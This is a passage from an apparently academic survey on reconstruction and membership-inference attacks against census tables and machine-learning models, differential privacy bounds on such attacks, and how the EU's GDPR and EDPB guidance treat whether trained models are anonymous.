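Sánchez, Jebreel and colleagues (2024), in *An examination of the alleged privacy threats of confidence-ranked reconstruction*, reran the experiments with the same code and counted how many people shared each row. The top-ranked rows were the most common ones. If ten people share a row, an attacker has at most a 1 in 10 chance of picking the person behind a given record. Rows that were rare in the reconstructions were almost never rare in the data. The 100 runs also produced between 4 and 48 times as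 many distinct false rows as there were distinct rows in the data.

This pattern arises partly because the ranking counts every copy of a row within each table. A row that appears ten times in each of 100 tables scores 1,000, while a unique person's row that appears once in every table scores 100, even though the attacker has equally good reason to believe that both rows are real. The critics therefore showed that this ranking doesn't identify the people most at risk, but they didn't show that an attacker has no way to find them.

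Dick and colleagues replied that having the same row as someone else doesn't protect a person's attributes. If two 46-year-old married men have the same race, education, income and citizenship status, an attacker who learns the row learns both men's income without having to tell them apart. Sánchez and colleagues answered that this works only if nobody else in the data has the same public attributes and a different income, the data cover the whole population, and the reconstructions contain no conflicting rows. They argued that the many false rows violate the last condition.

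That objection is based on a count of every false row from every run, but rows that appear only once or twice rank at the bottom, where an attacker would ignore them. Sharing a row does reduce the effect of including any one person. If ten people share a row and one of them leaves the data, the attacker will probably still reconstruct the row and draw the same conclusion about the person who left. The inference may harm that person, but it depends little on their own record.

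### Proving a guess from the published tables

Sometimes an attacker can be certain that a reconstructed detail is correct without seeing the private data. Suppose a block has three residents. The tables show that one is male and two are female, that two are adults and one is a child, that one is Asian and two are White, and that both adults are White. The child must be Asian, because every set of residents that fits the tables includes an Asian child. The attacker can't tell from these tables whether the child is a boy or a girl, but could with one more table showing adults by sex.

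*Generate-then-Verify* (2025) automates this reasoning. The method builds 100 data sets that match the published statistics and keeps only the claims that hold in all of them, such as "exactly one resident is an Asian child". For each of these claims, it then searches for a matching data set in which the claim is false. If none exists, the claim must be true.

Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023) applied similar reasoning to the whole country in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, using 34 of the 180 sets of published tables. For each block, they calculated how much two reconstructions could differ while both matched the tables. In 70% of blocks, with 97 million residents, only one reconstruction was possible. Anyone can repeat the calculation from public data, so an attacker knows which blocks these are. However, this certainty applies to ages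 in bands, such as 25 to 29, and to the swapped file, where a record may not belong to anyone who lived on that block.

The team simulated an attacker who attached names to the reconstructed records using a list of names, addresses, sexes and birth dates. When a person on the list matched a record by block, sex and age, the attacker copied the record's race and ethnicity to that person. The team called this a putative match, and counted it as confirmed if the race and ethnicity agreed with the person's actual census answers. Precision is the share of putative matches that were confirmed.

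The table gives the precision for an attacker with an accurate list. It compares the attack with guessing each block's most common combination of race and ethnicity, and with random guesses in proportion to the block's population.

| Source of the guess | Everyone | People unlike their neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructed records | 77.9% | 95.2% |
| Most common answer on the block | 76.6% | 2.5% |
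| Random guess in proportion to the block | 66.3% | 20.2% |

In the column for everyone, the reconstruction is barely better than assuming that people resemble their neighbours, as the critics had said. The other column covers 3.36 million people who lived on blocks with only one possible reconstruction. Each was the only person of their sex and age group on the block, and their race or ethnicity was not the block's most common one. The attacker made a claim about 2.42 million of them and was right about 2.30 million. The whole group is only about 1.2% of the 276 million people in the comparison, so it has little effect on the national figure.

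With commercial marketing lists from around 2010, precision fell to 41.2% overall but was still 95.4% for people unlike their neighbours. Only 37% of the commercial records matched a census record on person, block, sex and age group. Even an attacker with the true census answers would have reached only 49.4% precision overall with these lists, which means much of the error came from attaching names rather than from the reconstruction.

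The 95% figure slightly overstates what an attacker would know. Abowd and colleagues used people's true answers to decide who differed from their neighbours. An attacker would have to pick out reconstructed records that look different, some of which may be there only because of swapping, so the precision could be lower. The attacker would also need some true answers to estimate that precision, perhaps from a small survey. Abowd and colleagues note that an agency can supply this information by publishing the accuracy of such an attack, as the Bureau has now done.

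The two sides' findings don't contradict each other. The critics showed that the national averages were not evidence of a breach and that the most repeated rows belong mostly to people who resemble their neighbors. The Bureau's team showed that an attacker could use the tables to make highly precise inferences about a small group, and could check from public data where the reconstruction is unique. The attack inferred only race and ethnicity, which many people don't hide, but the tables also covered household relationships, which the team didn't try to reconstruct.

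The same distinction helps clarify the dispute over the Bureau's new method for the 2020 census, which adds noise to the statistics. *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* argues that race and ethnicity are even easier to infer from tables protected this way than they were in the Bureau's original attack. When Abowd and colleagues applied the new method to the 2010 data, precision for people unlike their neighbours fell to 21.8%, about the same as random guessing. Both results can be true, because an attacker can still guess that a person resembles the neighbours when one block's counts are noisy. Swapping half of all households still left precision at 77.9% for people unlike their neighbours.

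### Reconstruction sets with a known error rate

Attackers can seldom prove that a guess about a training record is correct. The regression example in the first section is an exception, because its equations have only one solution. An attacker without such equations may still be able to state an error rate. *Conformal Prediction for Offensive Security* (Cherubin, 2026) does this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that replaces a single guess with a set of plausible values that contains the truth with a chosen probability.

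Suppose an informed attacker wants to know the target's age. In its simplest form, the method works as follows:

1. The attacker draws many people from a similar population and, for each one, trains a model on the known records plus that person's. Each run pairs a model with the age that went into it.
2. The attacker uses most of these pairs to train a predictor that guesses the age from the model's parameters.
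3. The attacker tries the predictor on the remaining pairs and finds that, say, 90% of its errors are at most seven years.
4. The attacker runs the predictor on the real model. If it returns 40, the attacker reports an age between 33 and 47.

If the target comes from the same population as the simulated people, the error on the real model comes from the same distribution as the simulated errors. The interval therefore contains the true age about 90% of the time, even with a poor predictor, which only makes the interval wider.

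Cherubin used a refinement in which the interval's width varies from person to person. The attacker tried to recover the records of 5,000 people in the Adult census data, each from a logistic regression model trained on that person's record and the records the attacker already knew. The attacker trained on 100,000 simulated models and aimed for 90% coverage, meaning the interval should contain the true value for 90% of targets.

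| Field | Average interval, ordinary training | Average interval, differential privacy (ε = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Age (years) | 15.3 | 44.6 |
| Education (numeric level) | 2.7 | 8.8 |
| Hours worked per week | 10.9 | 43.4 |

Coverage was 90% or more in every case, but that alone doesn't reveal a leak, because an interval that includes every possible age is always right. A leak shows up as a narrower interval. With differential privacy, the predictor's single guesses were no better than always guessing the median of the known records. The equations in the first section could in principle recover these records exactly from an ordinary logistic regression, so the experiment is more useful as a demonstration of the error rate than as a stronger attack.

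The guarantee doesn't extend to whole records, because the attack treats each field separately. Without differential privacy, coverage for the six fields ranged from 91% for age to 100%, which implies only that all six intervals were right for at least about 70% of targets.

Coverage is also an average over people. A method could have 90% coverage by always being right about 9,000 ordinary people and always wrong about 1,000 unusual ones. An attacker who acts only on the narrowest intervals also has no guarantee that 90% of those are right. But the attacker can simulate as many targets as they like, so they could measure how often narrow intervals are correct in the simulations, and rely on that figure if the simulated people resemble the real targets. Cherubin acknowledges that some records will fall outside their intervals, and shows one record whose capital gain fell outside its interval.

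### A membership test run over a list of candidates

As the first section explained, an attacker who runs a membership test on a long list of candidates usually gets a few true records buried in false positives. Levi works out how low the false-positive rate must be to avoid this. Let n be the number of training records and δ a small probability of failure that the attacker will tolerate. The attacker's list contains n²/δ candidates, and the training records are random picks from it. The proof then has three steps:

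1. The list is so long that the probability of picking the same candidate twice is at most δ. The training records are therefore almost certainly all different.
2. Suppose each candidate outside the training data has a chance of at most about δ²/n² of wrongly passing the test. With n²/δ candidates, the chance that any of them does so is at most about n²/δ × δ²/n² = δ.
3. With a probability of failure proportional to δ, everything that passes the test is therefore a true training record. On average, the attacker recovers nearly as many records as the test would identify among the training data.

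With 1,000 training records and δ = 1%, the list has 100 million candidates and the false-positive rate must be about 1 in 10 billion. Researchers usually report the likelihood-ratio attack at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. At that rate, the test would accept about 100,000 false records and at most 1,000 true ones, so at most 1% of the accepted records would be correct. Nobody could confirm a rate of 1 in 10 billion by experiment, since estimating a rate of 1 in 1,000 for one photograph already takes thousands of models, so an attacker would need a mathematical argument about the test.

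The theorem makes strong assumptions. The attacker designs the family of data distributions, knows which member of the family the data came from, and draws up the list from which the training records then come. The attacker therefore starts with a list that includes every training record, and Kaplan and colleagues asked whether such an attacker has extracted the records or already had them. The test must also identify a share of the training records well above δ, and its error rates must hold for the data the attacker designed.

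Levi relaxes some of this for stochastic convex optimisation, a class of learning problems in which the error is a bowl-shaped function of the parameters. The attacker designs a manageable number of categories, each with an enormous number of possible records, instead of a list of records. For each category, the attacker calculates a single candidate from the model's parameters and tests only that. Levi proves that if a learner is accurate on every distribution, there is some distribution on which this attack recovers a constant fraction of the learner's training records. The attacker doesn't need to know the exact distribution if they can draw enough fresh samples from it.

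This result applies only when the number of features per record grows at least as fast as the eighth power of the number of training records. For 100 records, that is on the order of 10¹⁶ features, ignoring constant factors. Levi acknowledges that this requirement is large in practice.

The attacker must also be able to choose the distribution after learning which algorithm the developer uses. Levi shows that this requirement is unavoidable at the usual sample size. For any one publicly known distribution, a developer can modify an accurate learner to check whether the data look as though they came from that distribution. If they do, the learner outputs a model fixed in advance, and otherwise it trains normally. The modified learner is still accurate on every distribution, with slightly weaker guarantees. On the known distribution, its output almost always reveals nothing about the training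 records except that the check passed.

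## Differential privacy as a guarantee for each person

Levi's modified learner reveals almost nothing about its training records as long as the data look as expected. An unusual patient's record may itself make the data look unexpected, so that patient needs a guarantee that still holds in that case. Differential privacy provides one because its guarantee must hold for every data set.

### The definition, and a way to train that meets it

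A training procedure M satisfies differential privacy with parameters ε and δ if, for every two data sets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for every set S of possible models,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The symbols mean the following:

- D and D′ are the same data set, except that someone has swapped one record for another.
- M(D) is the model that comes out of training on D. It is random, because training includes random noise.
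- S is any collection of models, such as all the models that would lead a certain attacker to name Berg.
- e^ε is the largest factor by which the swap can change a probability. It is about 1.1 at ε = 0.1, 2.7 at ε = 1 and 2,981 at ε = 8.
- δ is a small probability added on top, which allows rare exceptions to the factor.

D and D′ can be swapped, so the limit applies in both directions. In the diagnosis example from the second section, the procedure produces model 3 with a probability of 80% if the patient has C and 10% if the patient has B. That ratio of 8 is the largest in the table. If only the diagnosis could change, the procedure would satisfy the definition with δ = 0 and e^ε = 8, which makes ε about 2.1.

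For neural networks, the usual method is DP-SGD, short for differentially private stochastic gradient descent. Hayes and colleagues describe each training step as follows:

1. The developer includes each record in the step with probability q.
2. For each included record, the developer computes the gradient, which is the adjustment to the parameters that this record calls for.
3. The developer shortens any gradient longer than a limit C to length C. This is called clipping.
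4. The developer adds up the gradients, adds bell-curve noise with a standard deviation of σ × C to every number in the total, and adjusts the parameters.

Clipping ensures that no record, however unusual, can change the total by more than C, and the noise hides a change of that size. After T steps, ε is roughly q × √(T × ln(1/δ)) / σ. With q = 1%, T = 10,000, σ = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, ε is about 3.4, and doubling σ halves it. In practice, developers calculate ε with more exact numerical methods. The guarantee covers an attacker who sees the noisy total at every step, so it also covers one who sees only the final model.

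### What the definition promises one named person

Let z be Berg's record, let D₋ be everyone else's records, and let R be the attacker's method, which turns a model into a guess. For any other record z′ that could have taken the place of Berg's,

P[R names z, if training used D₋ and z] ≤ e^ε · P[R names z, if training used D₋ and z′] + δ

The proof takes three steps:

1. Let S be the set of all models for which R outputs z.
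2. The attacker names z exactly when the released model is in S, whichever data set the developer used.
3. The two data sets differ in one record, so the definition applies to S.

If the attacker also makes random choices, the inequality holds for each outcome of those choices and therefore on average. S can be any set, so the same proof covers an attacker who only has to come close to z, who only wants Berg's diagnosis, or who combines the model with a marketing list.

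The inequality limits how much including Berg's record can raise an attack's chance of success, but not how high that chance can be, because the probability on the right can already be large, as it is for the attacker who always guesses Berg's record. If ε = 1 and δ is negligible, an attack that outputs z 0.1% of the time without Berg's record can do so at most 0.27% of the time with it.

Applying the definition to the models on which the attacker fails gives another limit. If an attack on Berg succeeds 30% of the time without Berg's record, it fails 70% of the time. At ε = 1 it must still fail at least 70%/2.718, or 26%, of the time with the record, so its success rate can't exceed 74%. Combining the two limits, with δ = 0, gives the largest possible effect of inclusion for any person and any attacker:

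(e^ε − 1) / (e^ε + 1)

This quantity, which the section on individual risk identified as the one to bound, is 5 percentage points at ε = 0.1, 46 points at ε = 1 and 99.9 points at ε = 8. At ε = 8, the definition alone therefore allows nearly complete exposure.

### From one person to a success rate

The bounds on reconstruction robustness come from averaging over the attacker's prior. Suppose the target is drawn at random from that prior, and κ is the baseline, the success rate of the best guess made without access to the model.

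1. For each possible target, the attacker's success rate is at most e^ε times what it would be if the developer had trained on some fixed stand-in record instead, plus δ.
2. A model trained on the stand-in contains no information about the target, so any guess based on it is a blind guess and succeeds at most a fraction κ of the time.
3. The average success rate is therefore at most e^ε × κ + δ.

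Balle and colleagues proved this for δ = 0. With ε = 1 and κ = 1/1,000, the ceiling is 0.27%. With ε = 8 and the same κ, it is 298%, which sets no limit because it is above 100%. With ε = 8 and κ = 1/1,000,000, it is 0.3%.

Swanberg and colleagues have a tighter formula, which is easiest to understand through odds. The odds of a guess are the probability that it is right divided by the probability that it is wrong. If δ = 0, every alternative to the true record would have produced the released model with at least 1/e^ε times the probability. Seeing the model can therefore multiply the odds of any guess by at most e^ε, and a guess with a prior probability of κ ends up with a probability of at most

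e^ε / (e^ε − 1 + 1/κ)

| What the attacker must guess | Baseline κ | Ceiling at ε = 1 | Ceiling at ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One evenly split yes/no field | 1 in 2 | 73% | 99.97% |
| Which of 10 records | 1 in 10 | 23% | 99.7% |
| Which of 1,000 records | 1 in 1,000 | 0.27% | 75% |
| Which of a million records | 1 in a million | 0.0003% | 0.30% |

For the yes/no field, the formula simplifies to e^ε/(1 + e^ε). To keep an attacker's success rate below 55% on such a field, a developer would need an ε of about 0.2.

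These ceilings are averages over the prior, so they don't hold for each person. At ε = 8, an attacker can identify at most 75% of targets drawn with equal probability from a list of 1,000. But the limits in the previous subsection allow the same attacker to identify one person on the list 99.97% of the time, even if the attack would name that person only 0.1% of the time without their record. A procedure that responds strongly to that person's record and weakly to the rest could reach 99.97%. At ε = 1, the limit for that person is 0.27%, so a small ε protects individuals as well as the average.

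### What the full trade-off curve adds

A single pair of ε and δ describes a training run crudely, because the same run satisfies the definition for many pairs, with a larger ε for a smaller δ. Kulynych and colleagues instead use f-differential privacy, which describes a procedure by a curve. For each false-positive rate, f gives the smallest share of training records that any membership attack would miss. Their bound on reconstruction, attribute inference and singling out is

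success ≤ 1 − f(κ)

This is the earlier argument that the success rate of membership inference is an upper bound on that of reconstruction, with κ as the false-positive rate. At that rate, the best membership test detects a fraction 1 − f(κ) of training records.

Consider one release in which the noise has the same standard deviation as the largest change a single record can cause. At δ = 10⁻⁵ this gives an ε of about 4.4. For an attacker with a list of ten equally likely candidates, the ceilings are very different:

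| Method | Ceiling for ten candidates |
|---|---|
| e^ε × κ + δ | Above 100% |
| Odds formula, plus δ | 90% |
| Full curve, 1 − f(κ) | 39% |

For the same model and noise, the largest effect of inclusion is also smaller when calculated from the curve (38 percentage points) than from ε (about 97).

For the state-level tables of the 2020 US census, which have ε = 10.6 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰, Kulynych and colleagues report that the standard formula gives an upper bound of more than 99 points on an attacker's gain over the baseline. An intermediate method lowers the bound to 73 points, and theirs lowers it to 52. A gain of 52 points would still be serious, though this bound is for the worst-case baseline. They also trained a language model to classify the sentiment of sentences, requiring that no attacker gain more than 15 points. By their calculation, about 20% less noise was enough, which raised accuracy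 from 52% to 70%.

They expect that their bound can't be improved in general but haven't proved it. It can be improved in particular cases, such as a yes/no field with uneven odds, and Swanberg and colleagues have since obtained lower ceilings for attacks on a single record. Training runs with the same ε can also differ in how vulnerable they are to reconstruction. Hayes and colleagues trained digit classifiers with an ε of 4 and the same δ and number of steps, but varied the share of records used in each step. Their attack picked the target from ten candidates about 32% of the time when each step used nearly all records, and about 15% of the time when each step used 1% of them. In the 1% case, no attack could have succeeded more than about 20% of the time.

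### Whether a large ε is enough against reconstruction

Membership is often not secret. Everyone may know that Berg uses a social network, while what Berg posted there is private. Balle and colleagues found that values of ε much too large to stop membership inference still stopped their reconstructor networks. If that holds in general, developers who only need to prevent reconstruction can add far less noise.

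A large ε can still protect a record with many unknown numbers, because the attacker's baseline chance of reconstructing it is tiny. Suppose a target consists of 784 numbers, as many as the pixels of an MNIST digit, and the attacker knows only that it lies in a ball of radius 1. A guess succeeds if it is within a distance of 1/2 of the target. A single guess covers at most (1/2)⁷⁸⁴ of the ball, or about 10⁻²³⁶. Even at ε = 100, where e^ε is about 10⁴³, the attacker's chance of success is below 10⁻¹⁹². For a record with d numbers, reconstruction is hopeless as long as ε is small compared with d.

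The experiments fit this. The stronger attack by Hayes and colleagues, which uses the noisy gradients but starts without candidate images, began to work on images of digits between ε = 100 and ε = 1,000. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, which have about four times as many pixel values per image, it began to work between ε = 1,000 and ε = 10,000.

The argument assumes that the attacker knows little about the record. Knowing that the image is a handwritten digit narrows the possibilities far more than knowing that it lies in a ball. The record's 784 numbers don't protect Berg if the attacker already has 783 of them. If the attacker has everything except the answer to one yes/no question, the baseline is 1 in 2, and the ceiling on the attacker's chance of success at ε = 8 is 99.97%.

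Some secrets have few plausible values. Swanberg and colleagues calculated how small ε must be to keep an attacker from gaining more than 5 points, on a scale where 0 means no better than before and 100 means certainty. For a random nine-digit number, ε = 17.8 is enough. For names in a collection of company emails, where the surrounding text suggests who is meant, ε must be at most 2.37. For nine-digit passwords that people choose themselves, it must be at most 0.25, because so many people choose 123456789. At ε = 10, an attacker gains practically nothing on a random nine-digit number but could become almost certain of the most common password.

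Balle and colleagues also proved a converse, which shows why the argument needs small baselines. Suppose an attacker has narrowed a person's record to two candidates and thinks one is 73% likely and the other 27%. If the model never helps such an attacker do better than guessing the likelier record, whichever two records they are, the training procedure must satisfy differential privacy with ε = 1 and δ = 0. A developer who wants this protection against attackers with only two candidates left therefore can't use a weaker guarantee.

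*A Sharp Transition in Data Reconstruction under Differential Privacy* (Cairney-Leeming, Bombari and Mondelli, September 2026) proves that accurate reconstruction of a target with d unpredictable numbers is impossible if the privacy parameter ρ is much smaller than d, whatever the training procedure. It also gives an attack on linear regression that succeeds when ρ is much larger than d. The parameter ρ comes from a variant called zero-concentrated differential privacy. A ρ of 1.05 implies ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁵, and for large values ε and ρ are of similar size.

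The attack uses the balance from the regression example in the first section to calculate the missing record's pull on the parameters. That pull points in the direction of the missing record. Because the developer added noise to the coefficients, the attacker gets only an approximate direction. The attacker then sets the length to that of a typical record. The sign can remain unclear, leaving two possible records, such as an image and its negative. When Cairney-Leeming and colleagues tested the attack on pictures of elephants and pandas at several resolutions, the error depended on the ratio of ρ to d.

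If the data occupy only s of the d dimensions, and the attacker knows which, the transition happens at s instead of d. Neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so an image has fewer effective dimensions than pixels. Similarly, if the attacker knows part of a record, only the unknown fields count. If those fields follow independent normal distributions, the lower limit on the attacker's mean squared error, as a fraction of the error from a blind guess, is e^(−2ρ/d), where d is the number of unknown fields. With ρ = 1.05, this is 99.8% for 1,000 unknown fields, 81% for ten and 12% for one. The same training run therefore guarantees almost complete protection to someone the attacker knows nothing about, but very little to someone with only one unknown field.

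A developer who quotes a reconstruction bound has to choose a baseline, and a low baseline makes the risk look small. Kulynych and colleagues warn that this could produce "privacy theater" and say that developers must justify the baseline. When the attacker already knows the person well, as a relative, colleague or insurer might, a realistic baseline is close to 1 in 2 for many sensitive facts.

### Bounds on error and bounds on probability

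Cairney-Leeming and colleagues bound the attacker's expected error, while the bounds from ε and κ limit the probability that a reconstruction comes close enough to a person's data. For the same release, the two kinds of bound can give that person different impressions of their risk.

For the ten unknown fields at ρ = 1.05, the expected error must be at least 81% of the blind guess's. This limit alone would allow an attacker to recover 19% of targets perfectly and guess blindly at the rest. If a reconstruction counts as a success when its squared error is at most a tenth of the blind guess's average, the baseline success rate is about 1 in 5,800, and Balle and colleagues' formula for ρ limits the attacker's success rate to 2.5%. So the probability bound is much better at ruling out near-perfect recovery, but only the expected-error limit rules out an attacker who reconstructs every target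 with slightly more error than the threshold allows. Bourne and Allison therefore recommend thresholds for secrets that are harmful only when recovered almost exactly, and expected error for images, where a partial likeness can do harm.

*Bounding Reconstruction Attack Success of Adversaries Without Data Priors* (Ziller, Riess and colleagues, 2024) compares two attackers facing the same noise. One has a list of ten candidate records, one of which is the target. The other knows nothing about the target record's content but can redesign the model so that its gradient is a copy of the record. Each record has 1,000 numbers, and the noise is as large as the clipping limit.

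| Noisy gradients the attacker sees | Success at picking the target from ten | Highest expected correlation between reconstruction and record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.9% | 3.2% |
| 10 | 97.0% | 10.0% |

After ten gradients, an attacker with a list of candidate records is nearly certain which one is the target, even though an attacker without a list has only an image that is almost pure noise. A developer who looked only at the noisy image would wrongly conclude that the record was safe.

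Raw error can also change when privacy doesn't. In the same setting, lowering the clipping limit from 1 to 0.01 reduces the minimum expected squared error from 1 to 0.0001. The attacker does no better, because the clipped record shrinks along with the noise. Both figures in the first row of the table stay the same.

### Hiding a record only among similar ones

Ordinary differential privacy hides the swap of one record for any other, however different. Margaryan and Gupta (2026), in *Ball Differential Privacy*, argue that preventing reconstruction requires less, since an attacker who can't tell a record from similar ones can't reconstruct it accurately. Their version applies the usual inequality only to swaps between records within a chosen distance r of each other. In the models they study, the largest change such a swap can cause is proportional to r, so the developer can add less noise.

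They tested this on simple classifiers at ε = 2. On a collection of bank customers' questions, ordinary differential privacy gave 27.1% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 63.6% when r was the median distance between records with the same label, and to 52.2% when r was the 95th percentile of those distances. On a collection of news articles, ordinary differential privacy already gave 85.6%, and the gain was about half a percentage point.

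The reconstruction bound is again e^ε × κ + δ, but only for attackers whose candidates all lie in one ball of radius r. The guarantee is weaker for more distant records. In their simplest calibration, a swap across five times the distance has five times the ε, so an ε of 2 becomes 10. The version they tested also doesn't protect labels. If a hospital trains a model to predict a diagnosis, the label is the diagnosis, which may be the field Berg most wants to hide. An unusual patient may also have few or no realistic alternatives nearby, so the attacker's list within the ball may contain only one plausible person.

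### What δ permits

A hospital with 10,000 patients could run the lottery release from the section on individual risk under differential privacy with ε = 0 and δ = 1/10,000, because swapping one record changes the result only if the draw picks that record. More generally, a guarantee with a given δ allows a procedure that publishes each record in full with probability δ. With a million records and δ = 10⁻⁵, this would expose ten people on average. Keeping δ below one divided by the number of records, as is commonly advised, still allows an average of almost one exposed person. The census tables' δ of 10⁻¹⁰ allows an average of 0.03 exposed people in a population of about 330 million.

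Noisy training leaks somewhat more than ε in rare cases, rather than exposing someone completely with probability δ as the lottery does. In the example with an ε of 4.4 at δ = 10⁻⁵, the same release also satisfies the definition with an ε of about 6.5 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. A person who sees only one pair of ε and δ can't tell which kind of procedure produced it. The odds argument holds for every released model only if δ = 0. With a positive δ, a few possible models may reveal more, and the developer might release one of them.

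### Whose data counts as one record

The privacy unit is what differential privacy protects as one item. If the unit is a record and Berg contributed ten, the guarantee for Berg comes from swapping the records one at a time:

1. Swapping the first record changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, ignoring δ.
2. Swapping the next one changes it by at most another factor of e^ε.
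3. After ten swaps, the factor is at most e^(10ε).

If ε = 1 for each record, Berg's ε is 10, and the ceiling on an attacker's accuracy for an evenly split yes/no field rises from 73% to 99.995%. The allowance δ grows even faster, because each later swap multiplies what the earlier ones added. A δ of one in a million per record becomes about 1.3% for ten records. These are worst cases, and DP-SGD usually does better, but the published ε guarantees Berg no more than this. Similarly, if the hospital releases a new model trained on the same records every year with ε = 1, the total ε can reach 10 after ten years.

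Developers can protect everything one person contributed by clipping each person's total influence instead of each record's, but they need to know which records belong to whom. Kulynych and colleagues note that this is often infeasible for language models trained on internet text, where facts about one person are scattered over many documents. In such cases developers usually protect single documents, so the bounds apply to each document and not to the people it mentions.

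Swanberg and colleagues assume that the targets' records are independent. If the records are correlated, as relatives' genetic data are, one person's information can affect the model through several records, and the bounds no longer limit what an attacker learns about that person. Replacing Berg's record would also leave a sibling's record in the data.

### Privacy loss varies between people

The published ε limits privacy loss in the worst case, and most people may lose much less. *Risk-Equalized Differentially Private Synthetic Data*, by Asiaee, Yan and colleagues (2026), uses a version of differential privacy that fixes the actual data set and gives each person i their own parameter, εᵢ. When the developer adds bell-curve noise to a result, εᵢ is proportional to how far the result moves if the developer removes that person's record. If removing Berg's record moves the result ten times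 as far as removing a typical patient's, Berg's εᵢ is ten times as large, for example 1 rather than 0.1.

In practice, typical records may lose far less privacy than ε allows, while outliers approach the limit. Researchers have measured similarly uneven exposure in ordinary models, but differential privacy limits the worst case. A large ε can therefore be harmless for most people but gives no assurance to the few who need it. A hospital also can't simply publish each patient's individual privacy loss, εᵢ, because these values depend on the private data and would reveal who the outliers are.

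Asiaee and colleagues propose giving outliers extra protection. Their method uses part of the privacy budget to estimate how unusual each record is, then gives unusual records less weight when training a generator of artificial records. On simulated data, this substantially reduced the success of membership inference against outliers, while reducing the weight of randomly chosen records did not have the same effect. On three real data sets, the gains varied. However, a model that learns less from patients with rare conditions may also serve them less well.

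### The price in accuracy

Hayes and colleagues took an image classifier pretrained on a large public dataset and retrained its last layer on CIFAR-10 with DP-SGD. Without noise, it reached 93.9% accuracy.

| ε (at δ = 10⁻⁵) | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 61.9% |
| 10 | 89.1% |
| 100 | 91.3% |

Raising ε from 1 to 10 recovered 27 of the 32 lost points of accuracy, which explains why developers like large values. But it also raises the ceiling on an attacker's accuracy in guessing a yes/no field, calculated from ε alone, from 73% to almost 100%. Other tasks lose less accuracy. Bourne and Allison report 96.1% accuracy for a classifier trained on the CelebA face photographs at ε = 16, one point below training without noise.

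The noise needed for a given ε also depends on the number of records. In the regression-type models that Margaryan and Gupta study, the influence of one record is inversely proportional to the number of records, so a data set ten times as large needs about a tenth of the noise for the same ε. A large hospital can therefore give every patient a small ε with only a modest loss in the model's usefulness, while a clinic with a few dozen patients may have to choose between a useful model and a meaningful guarantee. The very small image data sets in the first section had the same problem.

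## What data-protection law requires for each individual

Few developers can give every person a small ε without losing much of the model's accuracy, so many will release models with weaker protection or none. In the European Union, they then have to consider whether the model itself counts as data about the people whose records trained it. The EU's main data-protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), covers personal data, which Article 4(1) defines as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". The law calls that person the data subject. Recital 26, in the law's explanatory preamble, excludes anonymous information.

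If a hospital's model contains personal data, the hospital needs a legal ground for keeping it and passing it on, and a company that deploys it has to check that the hospital developed it lawfully. Patients also have rights over the model, such as a right to object if the hospital relies on its own legitimate interests as its legal ground. None of these duties apply if the model is anonymous. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities that enforce the GDPR, concluded in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that even unlawful training should not affect the later use of an anonymous model.

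A developer that claims its model is anonymous has to demonstrate it. The EDPB rejected the idea that trained models are always anonymous, because their parameters may still hold personal data in mathematical form. If an authority can't confirm the claim from the developer's documentation, it may conclude that the developer has broken the GDPR's accountability rule.

### What it takes to identify someone

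The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, adopted for public consultation in July 2026, explain that identifying people means distinguishing them from others in some context, so that it becomes possible to treat them differently. This doesn't require a name. If only one person on a street is both wearing a black suit and walking a dog, that description identifies them to someone watching the street's cameras. A reconstructed record without a name can therefore identify a patient if its details are distinctive enough for someone to act on.

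Under Recital 26, the only means of identification that count are those that the controller (whoever decides why and how to process the data) or another person is reasonably likely to use. The Court of Justice of the EU, the highest court on EU law, disregards a means if the likelihood of identification is insignificant in reality, for example because identification is impossible, would take disproportionate time, cost and labour, or is forbidden by law.

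The EDPB qualifies these exceptions. An organisation can't rely on a legal ban if there is evidence that the people concerned would ignore it, and a contractual ban doesn't count as a legal ban. The EDPB also warns against relying on an attacker's lack of motivation, which is hard to establish and can change. This weakens Francis's argument that an organisation can safely release data if attacks work on only about one person in a thousand. The EDPB lets the assessor weigh what an attacker would gain against the cost, but it considers most known attacks affordable on ordinary hardware and expects AI agents to make them cheaper.

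Some people have better means than others of identifying someone from the same data, and the Court addressed this in September 2025 in *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that winds up failing banks, had collected comments from a Spanish bank's shareholders and creditors. It replaced their names with codes and sent comments to the consultancy Deloitte without having told them that Deloitte might receive the comments. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, objected. The Court held that coded data can be personal for the organisation that holds the key and anonymous for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify anyone. The SRB still had to tell people about the recipient, because the data were personal for the SRB when it collected them.

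The ruling doesn't let a developer avoid the law by giving a model to someone who can't identify people from it. As the EDPB reads the ruling, if the recipient is reasonably likely to pass the data on to someone who may have the means to identify a person, the data are personal for that transfer and, indirectly, for the organisation that made it.

### Every person in the data

In paragraph 43 of the Opinion, the EDPB sets two conditions for a model to be anonymous. The likelihood of extracting training data directly from the model, including by probabilistic methods, must be "insignificant for any data subject", and so must the likelihood of obtaining it through queries, intentionally or not. The Opinion's summary omits "for any data subject", so someone who reads only the summary might think that a low average likelihood is enough.

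"Any" here may mean either that each person's risk must be insignificant or that the chance of at least one person being exposed must be. The second requirement is much stricter. If 10,000 patients each have an independent 1 in 10,000 risk of exposure, the chance that at least one is exposed is 63%.

The draft Guidelines point to the first meaning. In paragraph 22, the EDPB writes that the likelihood of identification must be insignificant in reality, but need not be zero. Under paragraph 36, a data set is anonymous as a whole only if that likelihood is insignificant for every person in it, though some may be better protected than others. Berg's risk may therefore be 100 times a typical patient's, as long as it is still insignificant. In paragraph 87, the EDPB adds that an identification technique can count as successful even if it works against only one person in a large data set.

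A hospital can't claim that its model is anonymous just because an attack's average success rate is low. Near-certain exposure of a few patients, like that found by Knolle and colleagues in medical models, is enough to defeat the claim if the law takes into account the attackers who could achieve it. This applies to inferring that someone was in the data as well as to reconstructing their record. The EDPB gives the example of someone who works out from a supposedly anonymous data set that Alex was in the original data and therefore belongs to a rowing club.

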